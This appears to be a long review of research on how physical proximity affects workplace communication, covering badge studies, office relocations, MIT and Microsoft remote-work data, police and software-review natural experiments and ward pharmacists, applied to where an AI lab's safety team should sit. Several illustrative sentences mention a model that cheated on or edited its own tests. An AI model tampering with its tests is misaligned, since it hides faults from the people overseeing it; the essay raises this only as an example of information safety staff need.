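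Ultra-wideband badges use radio signals to measure distance to within about 10 centimetres. *A temporal proximity network dataset from a wedding cocktail hour* (Stadlan, Kahn and Birkett, 2026) describes their use at a wedding. In a two-minute check against video, at least one of two badges reported contact in 11 of the 15 five-second intervals when it was present, and the researchers saw no false contacts. The check was not meant to show how well the badges would work at the party. Even accurate distance measurements can't distinguish people talking from people queuing, and the researchers warn that guests waiting for food or drinks probably counted as in contact.

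### What no proximity sensor shows

Even a perfect proximity sensor would record only contact, not what two people discussed or whether they understood each other.

More contact can also accompany conflict. In *Social interactions in isolated, confined, and extreme environments*, Cantisani, Schmutz and colleagues (2026) followed a later crew at Concordia with RFID-type badges for four two-week periods. When crew members had more recorded contact than usual, they also tended to report more conflict and less cohesion. The researchers note that the badges record an argument just as they record a friendly conversation. Twelve people isolated for an Antarctic winter are an extreme case, but two teams in an AI lab could also spend more time together because they are disputing a launch.

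Proximity sensors also miss video calls and chat messages. If a safety team moved to another city and replaced its corridor conversations with daily calls, the badges would show its contact with researchers falling to zero. A study that uses badges to measure the effect of separating teams will therefore tend to overstate the loss of communication unless it also includes records of calls and messages.

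A contact appears in the data only if both people wear a badge, so the share of pairs covered falls faster than the share of people taking part. At the wedding, 95 of about 220 guests (43%) took part, but only about 19% of all possible pairs of guests were covered. If 80% of each team in a lab agreed to wear badges, the data would cover 64% of the pairs that link the two teams. If even one gatekeeper didn't wear a badge, the data could miss much of the contact between the teams.

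Lost signals also leave gaps in the data. In a hospital study, *Close encounters in a pediatric ward* (Isella, Romano and colleagues, 2011), 188 of the 195 people invited accepted badges, but the researchers had to exclude 69 of the badges because the readers had lost their signal for at least a quarter of the time.

When Cattuto and colleagues randomly deleted 60% of the badges from their data, the overall mix of short and long contacts barely changed. But refusals to wear a badge in a lab probably wouldn't be random, since a researcher who finds safety reviews a nuisance might be less willing both to wear one and to talk to the safety team.

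Participants may also take their badges off. In the study by Cantisani and colleagues, about 40% of daily records from crew members showed no contact, compared with about 10% of those from wall-mounted sensors. The station's doctor noticed that some people had removed their badges deliberately, occasionally when they were withdrawing from the others. A day with no recorded contact could therefore mean that someone was isolated, wasn't wearing the badge, or both.

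Badges may also change the behaviour they are supposed to measure, as Stadlan and colleagues acknowledge. If safety staff and researchers know that their managers are studying how often they meet, they may deliberately meet more, or avoid being seen together. Comparing contact before and after an office move removes this effect only if it is equally strong in both periods, but people may well stop noticing the badges after a few weeks.

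## Sensor studies of offices before and after a change of layout

A change of layout gives better evidence about distance than existing seating does, because the same people keep doing much the same work in a different space. Researchers have used wearable sensors to study such changes at a British research laboratory and two American corporate headquarters. Contact between groups rose in the laboratory, while face-to-face contact fell sharply in both headquarters.

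### One laboratory in two buildings

Brown and colleagues studied a technology research institution with about 230 employees, which moved into a purpose-built building in January 2013. They invited three research groups and recruited 40 people to wear RFID badges for two working weeks in November 2012 and about two weeks in June 2013. The analysis covers the 24 who were present both times. They counted a contact only if there were two signals at least 30 seconds apart, which excluded people who merely passed in a corridor. Radio tags on the walls of offices, kitchens and meeting rooms gave the rough location of each contact.

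In the old building, staff bought lunch elsewhere or brought it from home, and often ate in kitchens near their offices. The architects of the new building wanted people from different groups to meet. They gave it a central cafeteria and put the two best coffee machines on the ground floor, opposite the main entrance, where most people would pass them in the morning. They deliberately put worse machines in the upstairs kitchens. The new building also had bigger laboratories and small meeting areas without doors.

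The badges recorded 1,669 contacts in the old building and 2,693 in the new one. Among pairs of people who had any contact, the share from different groups rose from 58.8% to 76.1%. Rank seemed to matter little, since people with more managers and subordinates in the study did not meet significantly more or fewer colleagues in either building.

The 76.1% is suspiciously high, because random mixing would produce at most about 70%. Twenty-four people in three groups of eight make 276 possible pairs, of which 192 cross groups, and unequal groups would make that share smaller. These researchers were apparently more likely to meet a given person from another group than a given person from their own.

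The way Brown and colleagues counted contacts in group conversations may have inflated the figure. If one person was in contact with two others at the same time, the researchers counted those two as in contact with each other. At a crowded cafeteria table, this rule could turn a few contacts between groups into many. Elmer and colleagues found that a similar assumption did not make badge data more accurate. Mixing between groups probably increased after the move, but perhaps by less than the reported percentages.

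### Floors, coffee and lunch

Each group sat together on one floor in both buildings, but the move changed which groups were neighbours. Brown and colleagues compared contact between each pair of groups, adjusting for group size.

| Groups | Old building | New building | Contact after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | Same floor | Two floors apart | About the same |
| B and C | One floor apart | Two floors apart | Seven times as much |
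| A and B | One floor apart | Same floor | 3.5 times as much |

Contact in the old building fits the Allen curve well. Groups A and C, the only two that shared a floor, accounted for the vast majority of contact between groups. In the new building, A and C stayed in contact despite the two floors between them, and contact between B and C increased the most even though they had moved farther apart.

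The sevenfold rise started from a very low level, since group B had little contact with groups A and C in the old building. Groups A and C may also have kept in touch because they knew each other from their years as neighbours. A safety team that had never sat near the researchers would have no such acquaintances.

In the old building, 28.0% of cross-group contacts took place in food areas, compared with 3.7% of contacts within a group. In the new building, the shares were 37.4% and 9.4%. Excluding lunchtime data lowered the share of cross-group pairs in both buildings, so meals helped groups to mix.

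But the cafeteria can't explain the whole change, because offices held even more of the cross-group contacts than food areas did, and their share also grew, from 38.7% to 45.5%. If the total number of cross-group contacts doubled from 100 to 200, for example, those in food areas would have risen from 28 to about 75, and those in offices from about 39 to 91. Some people may have met over coffee and then started visiting each other's desks, although the badge data can't confirm this.

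Allen measured the distance between desks, but people who sit 60 metres apart can still meet in the queue for coffee. Desk distance probably matters most in buildings where people have no other reason to cross paths, as in the laboratory's old premises.

### What two fortnights leave open

The 24 participants were volunteers and made up about a tenth of the staff. The findings about floors come from only three pairs of groups, and Brown and colleagues give no significance tests for the changes in cross-group contact. They had no comparison group in a building that stayed the same. Seven months passed between the two measurements, long enough for joint projects to start or finish. Since the cafeteria, the coffee machines, the meeting areas and the floor plan all changed at once, the study can't show how much each contributed.

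The new cafeteria may also have brought existing contact within range of the badges, which worked only inside the building. If two colleagues from different groups used to go out for lunch together and later ate in the cafeteria instead, their lunch would appear in the data as new contact. Brown and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair because the badges undercounted contact in the same way in both buildings. That may be true of contact indoors, but if people ate out less after the move, the badges would have missed less of their contact in the new building.

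Brown and colleagues measured again five months after the move, so brief curiosity about the new building is unlikely to explain the extra mixing. They can't say whether the increase lasted, and they warn against treating one research laboratory as representative.

### Two headquarters without walls

In *The impact of the ‘open’ workspace on human collaboration*, Bernstein and Turban (2018) followed two Fortune 500 companies, given the pseudonyms OpenCo1 and OpenCo2, as they replaced cubicles with open rooms of desks in the hope of increasing face-to-face contact. Bernstein and Turban gave staff sociometric badges and counted an interaction when two badges faced each other, were within 10 metres and picked up alternating speech.

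At OpenCo1, 52 people, about 40% of the staff who moved, wore badges for three weeks before the change and three weeks after it. Their face-to-face time fell by 72%, from about 5.8 hours per person a day to 1.7. They sent each other 56% more e-mails and 67% more instant messages. Executives told the researchers that productivity had declined on the company's internal measures, which are confidential.

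The test at OpenCo2 was longer, covering 100 people from one floor for eight weeks before the change and eight weeks after. Face-to-face time fell by 67% or 71%, depending on the statistical model, and e-mail rose by between 22% and 50%. Time together fell for 643 pairs of colleagues and rose for only 141.

The 72% figure from OpenCo1 is very uncertain. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 12% to a complete loss of contact. The interval for OpenCo2 is narrower, roughly 56% to 86%.

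The number of hours is also doubtful. OpenCo2's 63,363 minutes of recorded interaction, from before and after the change combined, come to only about 16 minutes per person per working day. OpenCo1's figure includes time with anyone at work, while OpenCo2's covers only time between participants, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap between OpenCo2's 16 minutes and OpenCo1's several hours. Bernstein and Turban thank Humanyze for its help in collecting the data, and earlier badges from that company did poorly in independent tests.

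Even so, contact probably did fall. Removing walls should, if anything, have made it easier for the badges to detect each other and pick up voices, which would have made any fall look smaller than it was.

Electronic messages can't have replaced all the lost conversation. At OpenCo1, each person sent about 11 more e-mails and instant messages each day but had about four fewer hours of recorded conversation. According to PBS's *Here's proof that open office layouts don't work*, digital correspondence rose almost as much as talking fell, but that compares the percentage change in the number of messages with the percentage change in hours of conversation.

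### Desk distance at OpenCo2

Neighbouring desks at OpenCo2 were about two metres apart both before and after the change. The main result is therefore about walls rather than distance, and doesn't contradict the Allen curve. But Bernstein and Turban also measured the walking distance between each pair's desks, and found that it mattered surprisingly little.

Each extra metre between two people was associated with 0.07 fewer minutes of face-to-face time over eight weeks. At that rate, a pair 50 metres further apart would spend three and a half fewer minutes face to face, whereas being on the same team added 41 minutes. When the researchers compared each pair before and after the change, they detected no effect of distance. They suggest that distance may affect face-to-face contact far less than earlier studies implied.

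That conclusion goes too far, because the analysis includes only the 1,830 pairs who interacted at some point. A hundred people form 4,950 possible pairs, so it leaves out nearly two-thirds of them. Allen asked in his surveys whether two people talked regularly at all, and distance may matter most by keeping some pairs from ever talking. The model also gives every metre the same effect, although the Allen curve is steepest over the first few metres.

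The strong effect of being on the same team fits Allen's finding that people talk more when they share a department or project. Bernstein and Turban don't report whether conversations fell more between teams or within them.

### Critics and replies

*Open workspaces and collaboration* (2018), on Michel Baudin's blog, objects that the sample was small and self-selected and that the study doesn't discuss what the employees did. Bernstein and Turban found no evidence in OpenCo1's personnel records that participants differed from non-participants, but those records don't show who likes to talk. Neither study had a comparison group whose office stayed the same, although OpenCo2 was redesigning its headquarters over several years and might have been able to provide one.

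Harris (2019), in *Maybe the time has come at last to shoot the workplace messenger*, repeats the objections of a colleague, Nigel Oseland, that monitoring may have changed how people behaved and that outsiders don't know how good the open-plan design was. Monitoring could have produced a false drop if people made a show of talking while the badges were new. The design is a more serious problem, because a badly planned open office might reduce conversation even if a better one would not.

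The workplace consultant Caroline Burns asked Bernstein about the design and published the answers in Workplace Insight's *Are open plan workspaces truly evil or is this just fake news?* The researchers confirmed that the density of desks and the technology had not changed, and that neither company had added new spaces for collaboration or quiet work. They had also dropped the rule that badges must face each other, which could miss the side-by-side conversations common at neighbouring desks, and found no significant change in the results. They could not tell Burns whether the offices already had meeting rooms, because that information was confidential. Burns noted that people might have moved their conversations to places where they weren't wearing sensors.

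Burns contrasts these companies with the Boston Consulting Group, which designed its new New York office to bring people together and gave nobody a fixed desk. Sensors recorded almost 20% more encounters there than in the old office, mostly between people from different teams or departments. Burns gives no sample size or definition of an encounter, so this is much weaker evidence than either academic study. It fits the idea that an open office has different effects when it also has new places to meet and staff who move around.

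Bernstein and Turban think people in the open rooms withdrew to protect their privacy. Someone who could see that a colleague was free might send an e-mail rather than talk in front of everyone else. Bernstein acknowledged in the Harvard Gazette's *Hate your open office?* that the original paper had not explained why employees stopped talking. Bernstein's later article with Waber uses the idea of the "fourth wall", the imaginary barrier between actors and their audience. Office workers build one by wearing large headphones or avoiding eye contact, and the habit spreads quickly because everyone can see it.

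This explanation is plausible, but the sensor data don't test it. Bernstein gave a supporting anecdote in an interview with Camerota, *The Open Office Revolution Has Gone Too Far*. A manager at a company known for its open offices described them as full of lively interaction, but a colleague pointed out that the noise came from behind the closed doors of team rooms.

Privacy could matter a good deal to whether people share safety-relevant information. A researcher whose model has just cheated on its tests may not want to discuss the cheating with a safety tester in front of 30 colleagues. But the tester might overhear the researcher complaining to someone else. The badges would not count overhearing as contact, so a fall in recorded conversation could overstate the loss of information in an open office.

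### Who mixes at printers and in canteens

Two other badge studies examined where people from different groups meet, but neither involved a move. Brown, Efstratiou and colleagues (2013), in *Tracking Serendipitous Interactions*, followed 61 people at a UK research laboratory for two weeks in 2012. They recruited more than 80% of the staff in the areas they studied, a much larger share than in the study of the move. They put radio tags in 26 rooms and measured how mixed each room's visitors were.

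The researchers measured the mix of visitors to each place with the Shannon index, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of visitors who come from each group. A room that only one group visits scores zero, and a room with equal numbers of visitors from six groups scores 1.79. Kitchens, printers, the cafeteria and the common room all scored high, and the researchers took this as a sign that these places were good for chance meetings.

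The evidence for that is rather weak. When the researchers grouped visitors by research team, the ten most mixed rooms all scored between 1.63 and 1.72, and the top one was a shared office. The index also counts visits rather than conversations, so two people who collect printouts an hour apart can make a printer room look like a place where people meet. The study also found that participants from countries where people are more comfortable with hierarchy tended to have a larger share of their contacts with colleagues in other job roles (a correlation of 0.31).

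In *Data on face-to-face contacts in an office building*, Génois, Vestergaard and colleagues (2014) measured contact between staff in a building of the French public health institute. For two weeks, 100 of the 145 staff, from five departments on two floors, wore RFID badges. On average, each participant met only about 15 of the others.

Who met whom was much more closely related to department than to floor. The three scientific departments formed a loose cluster even though one of them was upstairs, while human resources and logistics were more isolated. Similarly, floors didn't determine which groups met in the British laboratory's new building. Génois and colleagues didn't know where individuals sat, so they couldn't test the effect of distance within a floor.

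Links between departments were also weaker. Among pairs who met at all, two people from the same department spent an average of 328 seconds in contact over the fortnight, compared with 134 seconds for two people from different departments. Pairs from different departments also had fewer contacts in common, as Granovetter's theory of weak ties predicts. In just over two minutes a fortnight, someone could mention that a model has been editing its tests, but probably couldn't explain how.

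Génois and colleagues call the few people who connected the departments "linkers". About half of a linker's contacts were in their own department and half were outside it. Linkers tended to lie on the shortest paths between other people in the contact network, while people with nearly all their contacts outside their department did not. Most linkers played a similar role in both weeks, so a lab might be able to identify its own linkers from a fairly short study.

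Meals mixed departments less in France than they seemed to in Britain. In the ground-floor cafeteria at lunchtime, people mainly met colleagues from their own department, with some mixing among the scientists. In the canteen, which was in a separate building, departments hardly mixed at all. The researchers simulated people meeting at random whenever they were in the same place, and the result differed significantly from the real data, which indicates that people were choosing whom to sit with.

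One possible reason for the difference is that people often walk to a canteen with their own team and sit together, whereas a good coffee machine by the entrance attracts people one at a time. The British laboratory's cafeteria served coffee as well as lunch, and its visitors all came from research groups, which might have had more to discuss than epidemiologists and human resources staff. A shared canteen may therefore do little to link a lab's safety and research teams if they arrive separately and have no work in common.

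The British laboratory gave people new places to meet, and contact between groups grew, even across floors. OpenCo1 and OpenCo2 removed walls without adding such places, and people talked less although their desks were no farther apart. A safety team two floors from the researchers might therefore hear more from them if both teams shared a good coffee area than if they sat in neighbouring rows of an open-plan room. But a lab that gives its safety team a separate floor moves one team away from another and leaves the rest of the office unchanged, and none of these organisations did that.

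## Natural experiments and trials in which people were moved apart or together

Existing seating partly reflects who already works together, so moves that staff did not choose are better evidence of what seating itself causes. If a building repair or the order of incoming phone calls determines who sits near whom, the people who end up close together should otherwise resemble those who end up apart. Researchers call these cases natural experiments. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people at random themselves.

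Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, studied the Jussieu university campus in Paris, where asbestos removal forced laboratories to move in five waves between 1997 and 2014, often at short notice and with little say over where they went. Before the moves, laboratories in the same building were 2.75 times as likely to collaborate as laboratories in different buildings. During the moves, they were only 14% more likely to, and the difference was not statistically significant. Much of the original gap probably came from laboratories choosing neighbours they wanted to work with. The 14% may understate the effect of proximity, because it includes laboratories that had only just become neighbours, and new partnerships on this campus took years to appear.

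### Contact after everyone went home

Longqi Yang and colleagues studied about 61,000 Microsoft employees in the United States from December 2019 to June 2020, a period when the pandemic sent office workers home. According to Scimex's *How has working from home changed the workplace?*, remote work made collaboration more siloed, with less discussion between different parts of the company, and people spent fewer hours in scheduled meetings. This pattern would worry a safety team. But the employees worked on several campuses, so some were already far apart before the pandemic, and it is hard to tell how much of the change came from losing nearby colleagues.

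Carmody, Mazzarello and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Co-location on Human Communication Networks*, raised that objection and instead studied a single campus, using anonymised e-mail records for 2,834 researchers at MIT over 18 months from late December 2019. MIT halted research on campus on 23 March 2020. Carmody and colleagues counted two people as linked on any day when each e-mailed the other, and called the link a weak tie if the two had no contacts in common.

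When the campus closed, the number of weak ties in use on a weekday fell by 6.2%. The number of new ones, between people who had not been linked before in the data, fell by 38.7%, from about 98 a day to about 60. The records began only three months before the closure, so some pairs counted as new may have been old acquaintances who had last written to each other before the records began.

Links between research units as a whole did not change significantly, but individual members wrote more to the same people from week to week and made fewer new contacts outside their existing circles.

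The published version, with Carmody and Mazzarello as joint lead authors, gives a cumulative loss of 5,110 weak ties by July 2021, although its abstract says "more than 4,800". The larger figure seems to add up the weekly shortfall in the average daily count over 72 weeks, so a tie that stayed missing would count again every week. If so, about 71 weak ties were missing on a typical weekday, out of roughly 900. The 5,110 total comes to 1.8 per researcher, but this doesn't mean that each person lost about two acquaintances. MIT News' *Analysis of email traffic suggests remote work may stifle innovation* describes the lost ties as new ones, but the estimated loss of new ties was 2,930, with a margin of error wide enough to include a gain.

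### Who stopped meeting whom

Carmody and colleagues also sorted new weak ties by the distance between people's campus offices. This helps separate the effects of the closure from those of the rest of the pandemic, because worry or a lack of childcare shouldn't depend on how far apart two offices are. They used weekend e-mail to estimate what would have happened without the closure, since few people had come in at weekends anyway.

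| Offices on campus | Change in new weak ties, March 2020 to July 2021 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same laboratory | 1,765 more | 1,682 to 1,843 more |
| Different laboratories, within 150 metres | 588 fewer | 440 to 738 fewer |
| Different laboratories, 150 to 650 metres | 2,073 fewer | 7,564 fewer to 3,099 more |
| Different laboratories, over 650 metres | 138 fewer | 956 fewer to 740 more |

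The only clear loss was between people in different laboratories within 150 metres of each other. These people are the most likely to meet by chance without having a reason to arrange it, and a safety team one floor away from a research team is in much the same position. But the table doesn't show that people farther apart lost less. The estimated loss at middle distances is larger, but so uncertain that the true effect could be anything from a very large loss to a gain.

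The rise within laboratories probably reflects existing relationships rather than new ones. Carmody and colleagues suggest that people who used to ask small questions across a bench now had to send them by e-mail, so their relationships appeared in the records for the first time.

They also built a model of how such links form. Each simulated weekday, it picks pairs of people to connect, and a pair's chance of being picked depends on whether the two belong to the same research unit, have a mutual contact, have written to each other before or are strangers. In many earlier models, nearness raised every pair's chance of connecting by the same amount. Carmody and colleagues argued that putting two people who dislike each other in adjacent offices won't make them write to each other, so in their model nearness multiplies the effect of whatever else might connect two people, such as similar work.

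The numbers used in the model don't quite match that summary. Each reason to connect has a strength, which the model multiplies by a factor if the offices are within 150 metres of each other and divides by the same factor if they aren't. Being strangers has a strength of 2,000 and a factor of 2, so two strangers from different units get a weight of 4,000 if they are near and 1,000 if they are apart, and are four times as likely to connect when near. Sharing a unit has a strength of 90,000 and a factor of 10/11, which gives about 82,000 near and 99,000 apart. Nearness therefore slightly weakens the effect of a shared unit on e-mail in the model.

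When the researchers treated everyone as distant from March 2020, the simulated network lost about 65 weak ties a day, close to the real drop of 56. But they had chosen the model's parameters to reproduce the real pattern, so the match shows only that the explanation is possible. For the same reason, the model's forecast that a full return to campus would bring a complete recovery, which MIT News repeated, shows only a possible outcome. The model also leaves out any lasting damage that a long absence might do to people's willingness to meet.

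Weak ties recovered only partially when MIT reopened in September 2021, with many laboratories limiting people to three days a week on site. The number of weak ties jumped by about 68 more (interval 10 to 125) than it had at the start of the previous autumn term. Neighbouring laboratories accounted for a larger share of the new ties than expected, but the total number of new ties was no higher than predicted. MIT was still restricting group meals, and departments weren't holding large events, so three days a week on site might produce more new ties in a normal year.

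Sending everyone home is a much larger change than moving one team to another floor. The safety team can still meet researchers in the lift or the canteen, so it should lose less contact than the MIT researchers did. But moving one team could be worse in one way, because researchers who still share a room can settle matters aloud without the safety team hearing, whereas people who all work from home have to write things down or call a meeting.

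### Starting a relationship and keeping one

The laboratories Catalini studied moved only from one building to another. The moves put 383 pairs of laboratories into the same building and separated 248 pairs that had shared one. Catalini used 39,527 publications to track the pairs, comparing each pair with its own past and with pairs whose distance did not change.

Laboratories that came to share a building were 3.5 times as likely to publish together afterwards. Collaboration was rare to begin with, at 0.4% of pairs a year. Sharing a building added about 1.5 percentage points, or one more collaborating pair a year for every 70 or so new pairs of neighbours. Collaboration didn't rise before the moves, which suggests that laboratories weren't moving to be closer to partners they already had in mind. It rose only two years or more after a move. Joint papers take time to write, so people must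 have started talking well before that, but a month would still be too soon for an AI lab to judge the results of reseating its safety team.

The gain came mostly from laboratories whose earlier papers had little in common. Catalini's explanation is that people in the same field already meet at conferences and read the same journals, while people in different fields may not know about each other's work until they share a building. The estimates for laboratories with similar and dissimilar papers are too imprecise to be sure that the two groups differ.

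Separation had no significant effect on whether laboratories collaborated. Catalini infers from this that proximity mainly helps people find each other, and that partners who already know each other can keep working together at a distance. Clancy reaches a similar conclusion after reviewing this study and others in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*. If the same is true in an AI lab, separating two teams that have worked side by side for years would do much less harm than seating a newly hired safety team apart from the start.

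The evidence for that half of the argument is thin. In one of Catalini's models, joint papers fell by an estimated 36% after separation, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 66% to a rise of about 18%. A lab that lost half the joint work between two teams would still be within that range. There were also signs of a decline among laboratories in similar fields, whose position is closer to that of safety and research staff who work on the same models.

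People can also find each other without sharing a building. *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, by Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, describes a randomised trial at Harvard Medical School with 402 participants, most of whom had registered interest in a medical imaging grant. Applicants had to attend one of three evening events. The researchers randomly divided each evening's guests among four rooms of about 30 to 40 people. For 90 minutes, half the people in each room stood beside posters of their ideas while the other half walked round, and then they swapped.

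About five weeks later, 0.28% of pairs who had been in the same room applied for a grant together, compared with 0.16% of pairs who had attended on the same night in different rooms. This is a 75% increase from a single evening, but the numbers are small. 19 same-room pairs applied, compared with about 11 expected by chance, which is less than one extra application per room. The result is on the border of statistical significance and would have disappeared if a few pairs had decided differently.

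However, two people need to know each other better to apply for a grant together than a safety tester needs to know a researcher to ask about an odd training run. Many more pairs in the trial may have got to know each other well enough to ask such questions than applied for a grant together. The trial is the best evidence that a lab can create ties between teams by arranging meetings, wherever the teams sit.

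Attending on the same evening had no significant effect, even though everyone mingled over refreshments in the break. Having something in common also helped. Of the pairs from the same room who applied together, 58% worked in the same clinical area, compared with 27% of those from different rooms. In *Engineering serendipity*, Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2021) used sociometric badges to track who met whom among 15,817 pairs of scientists at a medical research symposium. In a summary of that work, Guinan, Ganguli and colleagues (2021) report that people learned more from each other when they shared some interests, but could see each other as competitors when they worked in the same field.

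This seems to conflict with Catalini's finding that dissimilar laboratories gained most. The length of contact may explain the difference. Two people with little in common won't make much progress in 90 minutes, but they may find a shared problem after two years in the same building. Safety and research staff at an AI lab already share much of their technical background, so short meetings might work fairly well for them, as long as they don't see each other as opponents.

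### Help from the next desk

A safety team needs other staff to know it exists and to explain things to it. In *Face-to-Face Communication in Organisations*, Battiston, Blanes i Vidal and Kirchmaier (2020) studied this kind of explanation among staff who handled emergency calls for Greater Manchester Police. A call handler questions the caller and types a description of the incident into a log. A radio operator then reads the log and sends an officer. From November 2009 to January 2012, handlers and operators worked in four buildings across the city. A computer gave each call to the next free handler in any building, while the operator was determined by where the incident happened, so whether the two shared a room was close to random.

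When the two shared a room, officers reached the incident 2% faster. The log sometimes left out what the operator needed or buried it among details that didn't matter for sending an officer, so it was quicker to ask. The gain was larger when the two happened to sit closer together in the room, and when they had worked together for longer.

Helping took time, and handlers who shared a room with the operator spent 2.5% longer unavailable for new calls. They helped less when they were busy and in the month of their own performance review, when they had most reason to focus on their own results. A researcher close to a launch deadline may also have little time for a safety tester at the next desk. Managers who want researchers to answer testers' questions may need to give them credit for it, wherever the tester sits.

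The other study of help, *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2023, revised June 2026), covers work closer to that of an AI lab. It followed software engineers at a large American online retailer from 2019 to 2024. Before the pandemic, some teams at the retailer's headquarters sat in one building, while others were split between two buildings about ten minutes' walk apart. Whether a team was split often depended on whether there was a free desk near the team when somebody new joined. Colleagues had to review each piece of code before it went live, and the company's system stored their comments. The review data cover 1,055 engineers and about 174,000 comments.

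While the offices were open, engineers whose whole team sat in one building received 1.92 (23.9%) more comments per program than engineers on split teams. Once everyone was at home, the difference shrank to 0.57. Where people were sitting at the time can't explain that remaining difference, so a simple comparison of the two kinds of team would have overstated the value of sharing a building. By comparing each engineer with their own earlier record, Emanuel and colleagues estimated that losing nearby teammates reduced comments by 1.47 per program, or 18.3%.

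Engineers on teams split between the two buildings, a ten-minute walk apart, received no more feedback than those on teams spread across the country. This fits the steep initial drop in the Allen curve. It also means that even a modest move can reduce feedback, although the comparison is between one building and two, not between floors.

The missing comments all came from teammates. Engineers on other teams gave about the same amount of feedback to both groups. But the closure changed the distance to engineers on other teams equally for both groups, so the study couldn't detect any effect of distance between teams. Safety and research staff are usually on different teams, so the 18.3% is at best a rough guide for them.

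Engineers in the same building also gave each other 14.5% less feedback if even one teammate sat elsewhere. The company had an informal rule that if one person had to join a meeting by video, everyone did, which probably reduced how much teammates talked in person before and after meetings. If a lab moves one safety specialist to sit among researchers, that specialist may learn more, but the rest of the safety team may talk to each other less.

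New and young engineers lost the most feedback. Women lost far more than men (38.9% against 13.1%), partly because they asked fewer people for comments when they couldn't ask in person. Emanuel and colleagues detected no effect among older engineers who had been at the company longer. A safety specialist with ten years at the lab may therefore work well from another building, but a recent hire may not know whom to ask.

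### Effects on the work itself

Emanuel and colleagues could test whether more comments led to better code after the retailer called staff back to the office for three days a week in 2023. By then they were comparing teams based entirely at headquarters with teams that had members in other cities or permanently at home. Relative to engineers on the other teams, those on the headquarters teams became 1.4 percentage points less likely to write code that had to be withdrawn immediately, usually because of a serious bug. Only 3.5% of programs failed this way, so the improvement is large, perhaps surprisingly large given that engineers actually came in for an average of 1.9 days a week. They also became 2.2 points less likely to add files that were deleted within six months.

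The researchers had no data on comments for this later period, so they couldn't check whether extra feedback caused the improvement. That explanation is a reasonable guess, since the comments that disappeared in 2020 were disproportionately the helpful and well-explained ones. However, experienced engineers wrote less code of their own when they sat near their teammates. A lab should similarly expect its senior researchers to do less of their own work if they spend more time explaining their results to safety staff.

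The Manchester police reorganised in January 2012, putting all the handlers in one building and the operators in two others. Battiston and colleagues estimate that response times for violent crime rose by 8%, or about a minute for a typical incident. Everyone moved at once, so other changes in the reorganisation could have contributed. But pairs who had worked faster when they shared a room lost that advantage after the move, which suggests that the separation slowed responses.

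In Catalini's data, when laboratories that had become neighbours published together, they were 1.36 times as likely to produce a paper in the most cited quarter, but they may also have produced more little-cited papers. People who can meet easily can put more effort into a good idea, but they also have less reason to drop a weak one.

Catalini also compared the references in papers that laboratories wrote without each other, which may matter more to a safety team than the number of joint papers. Neighbouring laboratories gradually cited more of the same work, while laboratories that had moved apart cited less of the same work, even though they seemed to keep collaborating. A safety team that moves away might likewise keep its regular joint projects with researchers but fall behind on what they are reading and trying. Checking whether meetings still take place would not reveal this.

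### Do messages replace the lost talk?

Written messages replaced some of the conversation lost when people were moved apart. At MIT, people in the same laboratory began to e-mail colleagues they had previously only spoken to. Carmody and colleagues also note that Yang's group found more use of e-mail and other messages that don't need an immediate reply after Microsoft sent its staff home. In both cases, people already knew whom to write to and usually shared work that required an answer.

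In other results, being able to send messages did not make up for being in separate rooms. The Manchester handlers and operators could exchange messages in real time whichever building they were in, but they were still slower when they couldn't speak in person. Battiston and colleagues acknowledge that a telephone might have worked as well as sharing a room, because the study can't separate the value of hearing someone from the value of seeing them. At Harvard, everybody received a booklet with the posters and contact details of participants from all three evenings. They could have written to anyone in it, yet they were more likely to apply with someone from their own room.

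The retailer's engineers provide the clearest evidence on whether people make up for lost conversation by writing more, because their comments were electronic. Comments fell on the teams that lost the most conversation, and engineers on those teams also mentioned other channels such as Slack less often in their reviews. Before the closure, engineers who sat with their whole team asked 48.4% more follow-up questions online, and the difference disappeared when everyone worked from home. These exchanges accounted for roughly half of the total effect on feedback.

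The researcher's two-line note about the edited tests would need follow-up questions. A tester who reads it in the chat channel can ask how the model got at the files and whether it has done so before, but the retailer's experience suggests that the tester is less likely to ask if they never see the researcher. A daily video call may not solve this. Teams at the retailer already met for ten to fifteen minutes every day, often by video when they were split between buildings, and engineers on the split teams still received less feedback than those who sat together.

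## Where safety specialists sit in hospitals, banks, spaceflight and nuclear plants

Unlike most people in the office studies, safety specialists have reason to quarrel with their neighbours, because their job is to find fault with other people's work and sometimes to delay it. Sitting close to those people may bring a specialist more information, but it may also make objecting harder. Hospitals, bank regulators and nuclear regulators have had to decide how close safety specialists should work to the people they check, and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger shows how a warning can fail to get from one site to another.

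### A pharmacist on the ward round

By the early 1990s, researchers knew that pharmacists could prevent errors by reviewing an intensive care unit's drug orders. *Pharmacist participation on physician rounds and adverse drug events* (1999) describes how Lucian Leape and colleagues tested whether it would help to have a pharmacist present while doctors chose the drugs. At a Boston teaching hospital, a senior pharmacist joined the intensive care team on its rounds, stayed in the unit during the morning to give advice, and was on call for the rest of the day.

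The researchers searched the records of randomly chosen patients for preventable harm from prescribing errors. The rate fell by 66%, from 10.4 cases per 1,000 patient-days in 1993 to 3.5 in 1994–95. In a coronary care unit with no pharmacist on its rounds, the rate hardly changed (10.9 before and 12.4 after).

Only the choice of patients' records was random in this study, although PubMed, the index of medical research, labels it a randomised trial. One unit had the pharmacist and one didn't, so anything else that changed in the first unit over those two years could have contributed to the result. Still, a fall of two-thirds is large, and later studies also found reductions. In *On-ward participation of a hospital pharmacist in a Dutch intensive care unit*, Klopotowska, Kuiper and colleagues (2010) reported fewer prescribing errors and less harm in the Netherlands, where pharmacists had no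 well-established role on such wards. In *Pharmacists on rounding teams reduce preventable adverse drug events*, Kucukarslan, Peters and Mlynarek (2003) found a 78% drop in such events in general medicine, but the ward with the pharmacist on rounds had two pharmacy staff and the comparison ward had one.

Extra staff could explain part of such results, because a ward that gains a pharmacist's time may do better wherever the pharmacist works. A Taiwanese hospital provides a closer test of the effect of presence itself. *The effectiveness of intravenous (IV) to oral (PO) antibiotic switch (IVOS) interventions*, a 2026 review, reports that doctors there accepted 89% of the advice that pharmacists gave face to face on rounds, compared with 65% of the written advice they had received earlier. But patients' average stay also fell from 27.2 to 16.1 days, while their time on intravenous antibiotics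 fell by less than two days. Advice about antibiotics is unlikely to explain all of the shorter stays, so the two periods probably differed in other ways.

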